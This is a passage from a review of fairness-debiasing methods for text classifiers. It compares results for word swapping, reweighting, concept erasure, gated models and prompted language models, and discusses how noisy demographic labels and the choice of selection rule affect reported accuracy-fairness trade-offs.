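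They first tested existing debiasing methods on BERT, RoBERTa and three language models with three to eight billion parameters. They prompted the three language models without training them, and told them not to rely on stereotypes. The next table shows two of the methods for each encoder: word swapping, here with words for race, gender or religion, and EAR, the attention method from the GLUE tests. Each cell gives accuracy, the false-positive gap and the gap in the share of toxic comments missed.

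| Model | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.4 / 0.5 / 10.0 | 88.1 / 0.0 / 12.0 | 85.9 / 5.8 / 30.9 |
| with word swapping | 76.8 / 5.9 / 18.5 | 86.7 / 2.0 / 7.6 | 84.8 / 5.7 / 24.1 |
| with EAR | 79.2 / 1.0 / 11.7 | 87.7 / 0.1 / 7.1 | 84.9 / 5.0 / 26.5 |
| RoBERTa | 78.5 / 2.8 / 15.5 | 88.3 / 1.7 / 2.8 | 85.2 / 6.6 / 31.6 |
| with word swapping | 76.8 / 6.4 / 15.9 | 87.6 / 0.3 / 5.4 | 85.2 / 4.1 / 35.7 |
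| with EAR | 78.3 / 2.9 / 10.9 | 88.4 / 0.2 / 5.6 | 86.7 / 9.2 / 24.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 63.8 / 11.0 / 10.5 | 74.6 / 3.5 / 1.0 | 71.3 / 36.8 / 3.0 |
| with instruction | 65.9 / 1.9 / 3.8 | 77.0 / 0.4 / 6.4 | 78.1 / 7.0 / 4.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 69.6 / 7.1 / 13.3 | 79.8 / 1.4 / 3.7 | 77.5 / 21.1 / 5.2 |
| with instruction | 70.4 / 4.3 / 11.1 | 79.8 / 0.4 / 5.2 | 80.5 / 4.7 / 5.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 59.3 / 8.2 / 4.7 | 69.2 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 66.3 / 42.1 / 3.0 |
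| with instruction | 66.5 / 8.0 / 8.8 | 75.2 / 1.8 / 4.6 | 73.9 / 28.6 / 7.5 |

Each religion gap is the sum of how far the rates for Christians, Muslims and Jews are from their average, so it can be up to a third larger than the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Even allowing for that, the encoders' gap in missed toxicity is largest for religion.

Across the six existing methods and both encoders, average accuracy fell by 0.8 points for gender and 0.1 for race, and rose by 0.2 for religion. But when Wang and colleagues trained the encoders on comments about all three attributes together, the average drop in accuracy for gender disappeared. These results therefore provide little evidence that debiasing lowers accuracy more for one of these attributes than for another.

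Whether word swapping makes a classifier fairer depends on the definition of fairness. With BERT, changing the race mentioned in a comment shifted the predicted probability by 3.2 points on average before swapping and by 0.5 afterwards. But the race gap in false positives grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in missed toxicity nearly doubled. Comments about Black and white people differ in more than the name of the group, and the original classifier may have used that name to offset some of the other differences.

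The explanation-based penalty did better on missed toxicity. Wang and colleagues report that it narrowed gaps for race, gender and religion with little loss of accuracy. Most of their results are in charts, but they give figures for one explanation method, used with BERT to reduce racial gaps. One version cut the gap in missed toxicity from 8.9 to 2.1 points and lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 78.0%. Another, tuned to equalize false positives, widened the false-positive gap from 1.0 to 3.7 points. Several other figures in the same table are identical across columns that measure different things, which suggests copying errors.

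They chose the penalty weight that maximized the harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus the gap. This formula implicitly sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. At 79% accuracy and a gap of 9 points, one point of accuracy counts as much as about 1.3 points of the gap. Someone who cares more about the gap would need a different formula.

Combining the penalty with word swapping almost eliminated the effect of changing a group's name. Wang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of this combination, which matters because a classifier that gives every comment the same score would also show no effect.

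Wang and colleagues also tried to predict which finished classifiers would have the smallest gaps in error rates on the test data, but ranking them by their explanations or by their validation-set gaps did no better than chance. The validation sets had only a few hundred comments, and many models had similar gaps. A user of YODO or CPT who picks a setting from so little data could also choose poorly.

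The prompted models were less accurate than the encoders, which had trained on thousands of labelled comments. They also had much larger false-positive gaps for religion. The fairness instruction raised accuracy or left it unchanged, and it cut Llama's religion gap from 36.8 to 7.0 points. This is probably because the instruction made the models flag fewer comments. On a second sample of the same dataset, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy on religion from 65% to 87%, but the gap in missed toxicity grew from 8 to 36 points.

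### Correcting outputs without changing the model

Users of many commercial language models cannot retrain them or see their internal vectors. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) need only the probabilities that the model gives to its answers. They ask the model whether a comment is toxic and, in separate prompts, whether it mentions each of five religions. A logistic regression adjusts these probabilities to match labelled examples, and a fairness algorithm then learns a decision rule from the adjusted values.

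For false positives, the best rule has a simple form. Without a fairness requirement, it flags a comment if P(toxic) − P(harmless) is above zero. If the classifier wrongly flags too many comments about Islam, the rule subtracts a correction:

P(toxic) − P(harmless) − λ × P(harmless and mentions Islam)

Suppose the model gives a comment a 60% chance of being toxic and a 100% chance of mentioning Islam. With λ = 0.6, the result is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.24 = −0.04, so the comment stays up. If the chance of mentioning Islam were 50%, the result would be 0.08 and the rule would flag the comment. Because the rule uses this estimated probability, it does not need a group label for new comments, unlike the correction of Hardt and colleagues.

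Xian and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open models on 90,000 comments, 50,000 of them for the final test. They counted a comment as toxic if even one annotator did, so their accuracies can't be compared with those above. To compare trade-off curves, they measured each curve's area above the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the most common answer, with extra weight on small gaps. A classifier that never flags anything gets no credit on this measure, but it would under hypervolume with a distant reference point.

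The corrected classifiers generally had better curves than a mixture of the uncorrected classifier and that constant answer. With the open models, the probabilities generally worked better than the models' internal vectors, probably because of the amount of training data. In a separate test on census records, the probabilities worked best with fewer than 1,000 training examples, but the vectors, which have thousands of numbers each, did better with much more data.

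Leaving out the questions about religion did not make the results worse on the comments. The same was true of gender in the biographies. There, the probabilities for the 28 occupations alone were enough to predict gender with 88% balanced accuracy. Correcting the output can therefore make error rates more equal while leaving the protected attribute easy to recover. Someone who cares only about the errors can use this approach to avoid the accuracy loss that erasure can cause.

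## Changing the data: imbalance, reweighting and wrong demographic labels

Debiasing can also begin with the training data. If most of the happy tweets come from one dialect, balanced training can remove the link between dialect and sentiment by changing how much each example counts. Balanced training raised accuracy on the dialect tweets. On biographies, one version cut the gender gap from 16.0 to 9.7 points but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Wrong demographic labels weaken the effect. The reported loss in accuracy also depends considerably on which version of a classifier researchers report.

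### Weights for a four-cell table

Two labels and two groups divide the training data into four cells. *Balancing out Bias* compares several ways to balance them. In conditional balance, every group gets the same total weight within each label, which makes group and label independent. If n_y examples have label y, and n_yg of them come from group g, each example in that cell gets the weight

w = n_y / (number of groups × n_yg)

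Joint balance also gives every label the same total weight. With N examples in all, the weight is

w = N / (number of groups × number of labels × n_yg)

The table shows both for the dialect tweets, where the two labels are equally common, and for a version in which 90% of the tweets are happy.

| Tweets | Share, equal labels | Weight, either method | Share, 90% happy | Weight, conditional | Weight, joint |
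|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, happy | 40% | 0.625 | 72% | 0.625 | 0.35 |
| SAE, happy | 10% | 2.5 | 18% | 2.5 | 1.39 |
| AAE, sad | 10% | 2.5 | 2% | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| SAE, sad | 40% | 0.625 | 8% | 0.625 | 3.13 |

When the labels are equally common, each cell ends up with a quarter of the total weight, since 40% × 0.625 and 10% × 2.5 are both 25%.

Joint balance produces extreme weights when there are many labels of different sizes. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, count 88 female rappers and 42,130 male professors in the usual training set of biographies. Joint balance gives one female rapper's biography as much weight as the biographies of 479 male professors, compared with about six under conditional balance.

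Another option is to discard examples until the cells have the right proportions, but this can waste a lot of data. Joint balance leaves 88 biographies in each of the 56 cells, or about 5,000 out of 257,000. Conditional balance with unchanged occupation shares leaves about 37,000. Only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians are men, so balancing the genders keeps a seventh of the dietitians, and every other occupation must also be cut to a seventh to preserve the shares.

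*Balancing out Bias* reports these results for frozen BERT on biographies, averaged over five runs. The gaps are again root mean squares, in percentage points.

| What is balanced | How | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Gender overall | weights | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| Gender overall | discarding | 82.1 | 15.9 |
| Conditional balance | weights | 75.7 | 13.9 |
| Conditional balance | discarding | 79.4 | 9.7 |
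| Joint balance | weights | 74.7 | 7.4 |
| Joint balance | discarding | 66.1 | 10.9 |

Balancing gender overall does almost nothing, because it leaves the link between gender and occupation in place. Surprisingly, weighting for conditional balance did worse on both measures than throwing away 86% of the data. The weights are mild for most occupations, so they should not lower accuracy by 6.6 points. The reweighted classifiers used a learning rate a hundred times lower than the ordinary one, so they may not have finished learning. If so, these figures overstate the loss from weighting.

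### Giving the classifier the group label

Most debiasing methods try to hide the author's group. The gated model in *Balancing out Bias* does the opposite and takes the group as an input. It has one encoder E that all texts share and a separate encoder E_g for each group, and the classification layer C uses both outputs:

ŷ = C(E(x), E_g(x))

The shared encoder can learn what happy tweets have in common, while the others learn how each dialect expresses happiness.

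The next table compares this model with other methods, with accuracy followed by the gap in each cell. The twegets' vectors come from DeepMoji, a recurrent network pretrained on tweets, and the biographies' vectors come from frozen BERT. Balanced training means weighting the tweets and discarding some biographies to achieve conditional balance.

| Method | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6 / 31.0 | 82.3 / 16.0 |
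| INLP | 68.5 / 33.8 | 70.5 / 6.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74.3 / 22.2 | 81.1 / 12.7 |
| Several diverse adversaries | 74.5 / 18.5 | 81.1 / 12.6 |
| Balanced training | 74.0 / 21.5 | 79.4 / 9.7 |
| INLP with balanced training | 72.3 / 15.7 | 73.2 / 5.9 |
| Gated model | 64.8 / 65.2 | 82.4 / 19.2 |
| Gated model with balanced training | 74.9 / 13.8 | 79.4 / 9.2 |
| Gated model, encoders mixed equally | 72.7 / 30.2 | 80.8 / 11.6 |
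| Gated model, mix tuned for fairness | 73.5 / 7.1 | 80.5 / 11.1 |

Without balanced training, the gated model made bias much worse. In the training tweets, dialect alone predicts mood correctly 80% of the time, and a model that receives the dialect learns to rely on it. The test tweets have no such link, so accuracy fell by almost seven points and the gap doubled. Once balanced training removed the link from the training data, the dialect input helped, and the same model had the highest accuracy of any method on the tweets and a gap less than half the original.

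This approach requires knowing every new author's group. Mixing the group encoders equally avoids that requirement, and it worked fairly well on the biographies but hardly changed the gap on the tweets. Tuning the mix separately for each dialect produced the smallest gap on the tweets, 7.1 points, but it again requires knowing each author's dialect. The best setting gave the opposite dialect's encoder 64% of the weight for one dialect and 99% for the other, so it offset the model's bias by relying mostly on the wrong encoder.

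Balanced training alone left a gap of 21.5 points on the tweets, so the link in the data wasn't the only cause. Overcorrecting, by weighting the tweets so that AAE authors accounted for 40% of the happy ones instead of 50%, cut the gap to 11.3 points and raised accuracy slightly, to 74.5%. However, the right amount of overcorrection has to be found by testing, and overcorrection did not help the gated model.

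### How rankings change with the data

In their 2022 evaluation, Han and colleagues tested eight debiasing methods while varying the training data and keeping the test data fixed. They moved the training data's distribution P towards a balanced distribution Q with a single setting α:

P′ = (1 − α) P + α Q

At α = 0 the data are unchanged, at α = 1 they are balanced, and at α = 2 the original imbalance is reversed. About 90% of nurses in the biographies are women, so these settings make the share of women among nurses about 90%, 50% and 10%.

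Two of the methods penalize differences in training loss. Here L_yg is the average loss over examples with label y and group g, L_y is the average over all examples with label y, and L is the average over all the data. The class penalty sums |L_yg − L_y|, so it compares groups within each label. The global penalty sums |L_yg − L|, so it also discourages the classifier from neglecting a rare label. FairBatch is designed for the same goal but uses sampling instead of a penalty.

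The table gives results for the dialect tweets with the usual 80/20 link, and for a regression task that predicts how positive 2,883 Facebook posts are on a scale from 1 to 9. For the posts, performance is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, multiplied by 100, and the gap is the difference in correlation between women's and men's posts. The ranks combine performance and the gap, using the distance from a perfect classifier.

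| Method | Tweets, accuracy / gap | Rank of 9 | Posts, correlation / gap | Rank of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse adversaries | 75.7 / 10.1 | 1 | 69.0 / 14.3 | 3 |
| Global penalty | 75.6 / 10.2 | 2 | 65.4 / 15.0 | 6 |
| Class penalty | 75.1 / 9.3 | 3 | 65.9 / 15.0 | 5 |
| Adversarial training | 75.1 / 9.6 | 4 | 69.4 / 14.2 | 2 |
| FairBatch | 75.0 / 9.5 | 5 | 68.3 / 14.8 | 4 |
| Discarding examples | 75.9 / 13.1 | 6 | – | – |
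| Weights for joint balance | 76.0 / 13.8 | 7 | 63.7 / 15.3 | 7 |
| INLP | 73.2 / 18.0 | 8 | 70.5 / 11.5 | 1 |
| No debiasing | 72.5 / 39.2 | 9 | 63.4 / 14.8 | 8 |

INLP moved from eighth place to first. The global penalty fell from second to sixth, but its second place on the tweets means little because the top five methods there are almost tied.

INLP raised the correlation on the posts by seven points, but this may have little to do with gender, since removing gender information is unlikely to help that much. Han and colleagues suggest that INLP's linear structure suits a small dataset, where deeper networks overfit. Comparing it with a linear model that keeps the gender information would show whether they are right. They also conclude that debiasing can substantially improve fairness in regression, but no method except INLP changed the gap in correlation by as much as a point. INLP lost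 its advantage when the task was to predict how emotionally intense the same posts were. Its correlation was 0.66, against 0.67 for three other methods, and its gap was the largest of all. Discarding examples gave a correlation of zero on that task, probably because it left too few posts to learn from.

Class imbalance also changed the ranking. Weighting for joint balance ranked only seventh on tweets split equally between happy and sad, but when 90% of the training tweets were happy, it and the global penalty consistently had the best accuracy and combined scores. Both methods treat the two labels as equally important, while the others learn to predict "happy" too often. This advantage depends on the test set, which had as many sad tweets as happy ones. If 90% of the test tweets had been happy, predicting "happy" more often would have improved accuracy.

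The biographies illustrate this, because their test set keeps the natural mix of occupations. Balancing the training data made the ordinary classifier fairer on that test set but no more accurate. Adversarial training, with one adversary or several, worked best, perhaps because it does not use the 28 occupation labels and so doesn't estimate a separate loss for each small cell. FairBatch stopped working in the most reversed settings, where some cells were nearly empty.

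### Erasing dialect from skewed data

The link between group and label also affects methods that erase the group from a finished representation. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* tests this on the dialect tweets by changing the share of happy tweets that are AAE, with the reverse share for sad tweets. The experiment uses DeepMoji's vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about BERT and other transformers. Obliviator does not use the sentiment labels here. The table gives sentiment accuracy and the true-positive gap at two stages of erasure, when a second classifier can recover the dialect 65% of the time and 55% of the time.

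| AAE share of happy tweets | No erasure | Dialect recovered 65% | Dialect recovered 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 / 13.6 | 74.8 / 9.2 | 74.5 / 9.1 |
| 60% | 75.6 / 24.1 | 72.9 / 9.5 | 69.6 / 10.5 |
| 70% | 74.2 / 32.1 | 68.8 / 12.5 | 62.8 / 9.2 |
| 80% | 72.4 / 38.2 | 64.1 / 9.2 | 57.8 / 9.2 |

Near-complete erasure lowered accuracy by less than a point when there was no link, but by more than 14 points when there was an 80/20 link, which left the classifier not much better than guessing.

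Dialect and mood appear to be unlinked in the test tweets, because before erasure the difference between dialects in how often the classifier predicts "happy" is almost the same as the true-positive gap. On a skewed test set, that difference would be much larger. Demographic parity therefore can't explain this loss of accuracy, although it would limit accuracy to 70% on test tweets with an 80/20 link. In principle, erasure could have left accuracy on these tweets unchanged. As with INLP, the likely cause of the loss is that dialect and mood go together in the data used for erasure, so removing one removes much of the other.

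Balancing the data before erasure might prevent this, and there is some evidence for it from INLP. On tweets with the 80/20 link, INLP's accuracy was 68.5% on an ordinary classifier's representations and 72.3% on those of a classifier trained with balanced weights. The gap was also less than half as large with balanced weights.

As on the biographies, the last stage of erasure was not worth the lost accuracy. With the 80/20 link, reducing recovery from 65% to 55% lowered accuracy by another six points and did not narrow the true-positive gap.

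### Wrong demographic labels

Balanced training depends on knowing which group each author belongs to. Suppose the dialect labels in the 80/20 data are wrong for a random quarter of the tweets. Then only 65% of the happy tweets are labeled AAE, so tweets labeled AAE get a weight of 0.77 instead of 0.625, and the others get 1.43 instead of 2.5. The mislabeled tweets also get the wrong group's weight. As a result, AAE authors still account for 75% of the total weight of the happy tweets, compared with 80% before weighting. If the labels were 90% accurate, their share would fall to 64%.

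Differences in label quality could therefore be mistaken for differences between attributes. In the multilingual hate speech corpus, the inferred labels matched crowdworkers' judgments for 83% of users on age and 94% on gender. If these were the true accuracies, the same weighting would reduce an 80/20 link to 70/30 for age but to 59/41 for gender.

Wrong demographic labels also shrink the measured gap between groups, as with gender on Stack Exchange. If the two groups are equally large and the label errors are random, the measured gap is (2a − 1) times the real one, where a is the label accuracy. With 75% accuracy, the measured gap is half the real one.

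Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, tested six debiasing methods with demographic labels at eleven accuracy levels from 0% to 100%. They used criminal records with race labels and credit card records with gender labels. They gave the methods the wrong labels but measured fairness with the true ones, as did *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023), which flips sex labels with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Wang and Singh's fairness score is the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 means demographic parity.

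Wrong demographic labels mainly reduced the benefit of debiasing. The main classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its true-positive and true-negative rates, stayed fairly constant at every level of label error. For four of the methods, including reweighting, fairness rose steadily as the labels became more accurate. When fewer than half of the labels were correct, these methods favoured the wrong group.

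The other two methods also use the group label at prediction time, and their fairness followed a V shape, high when the labels were either 0% or 100% accurate. With only two groups, labels that are always wrong divide people the same way as labels that are always right. One of the two methods sets a separate decision threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. It was the fairest method when labels were more than 90% accurate, but at 70% to 80% all six methods performed similarly.

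Wang and Singh also tried to predict the party of 736 US politicians from their tweets, with gender labels from three existing prediction models. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 76.5%, and all three were much more accurate for men than for women.

| Gender labels used for debiasing | Best method | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.52 |
| Inferred | cost-sensitive training with a fairness constraint | 0.733 |
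| True | separate thresholds | 0.939 |

Using the inferred labels gave about half the improvement that the true ones did, with similar balanced accuracy. This is encouraging, but an 80/20 split leaves only about 147 politicians in the test set, so the scores are imprecise. The main classifier was a random forest that used short word sequences, not BERT. Wang and Singh recommend using inferred labels only if they are at least 75% accurate, although the shortfall in fairness changed linearly between 70% and 80% accuracy, with no jump at 75%.

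Having few labels is a different problem from having wrong ones. In 2022, Shao and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with dialect labels for only 5,000 of the 100,000 training tweets. The classifier lost hardly any accuracy when SAL, the spectral method from the Stack Exchange experiments, removed one or two directions, but it was nearly random after INLP. When researchers can label only a small sample, it may be better to check those labels carefully and use a method that needs few of them than to guess everyone's group.

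### Which version to report

Nearly every debiasing method has a setting that trades accuracy for a smaller gap between groups, so researchers have to choose which version to report. The most accurate version tends to be only weakly debiased, and the one with the smallest gap can be very inaccurate.

*Balancing out Bias* avoids both by choosing the version with the smallest gap among those above a minimum accuracy. For the reweighted classifier on biographies, the minimum was 73.7% on validation data, and the chosen version scored 74.7% on test data. The reported loss of 7.6 points partly reflects how much accuracy the researchers were willing to lose, as with the limit that Orgad and Belinkov set.

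Others combine accuracy and fairness into a single score. One such score is the distance to an ideal classifier:

distance = √((1 − accuracy / best accuracy)² + (1 − fairness / best fairness)²)

Fairness here is 1 minus the gap. *Balancing out Bias* takes the ideal to be the best accuracy and the best fairness found by any of the methods, while Han and colleagues, in their 2022 evaluation, set it at 100% for both. Kuzmin and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness.

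The choice of score matters. This table applies five selection rules to the same 16 classifiers for biographies, all from *Balancing out Bias*:

| Selection rule | Chosen classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | gated model | 82.4 | 19.2 | +0.1 |
| Smallest gap | INLP with reweighting | 73.6 | 5.6 | −8.7 |
| Distance to best results found | gated model, examples discarded | 79.4 | 9.2 | −2.9 |
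| Distance to a perfect classifier | gated model, encoders mixed equally | 80.8 | 11.6 | −1.5 |
| Harmonic mean | gated model, examples discarded | 79.4 | 9.2 | −2.9 |

Depending on the rule, debiasing seems to lower accuracy by almost nine points or not at all. Even the two distance scores disagree, although the version with a tuned mix is practically tied under the fourth rule. Another drawback of measuring distance to the best results found is that it depends on which methods are compared. The classifier trained on 37,000 biographies has a distance of 0.043 when compared only with other forms of balanced training, but 0.057 when compared with all the methods, because the larger group includes better results.

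The way researchers average the gaps can also decide which classifier looks fairer. Suppose one classifier has gaps of 10 points for both nurses and surgeons, and another has gaps of 2 and 16. The second looks fairer by mean gap (9 against 10) but less fair by root mean square (11.4 against 10). *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) recommends stating such choices. To compare methods without selecting one version of each, it proposes measuring the area under each method's whole trade-off curve.

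A fairness-accuracy curve still depends on the hyperparameter search that produced it. *Balancing out Bias* and the 2022 evaluation used the same tweets, the same encoder and mostly the same methods, but the later one tried 60 penalty weights for adversarial training and selected by distance to a perfect classifier. With adversarial training, the gap fell from 22.2 points in the earlier experiment to 9.6 in the later one, and accuracy rose from 74.3% to 75.1%.
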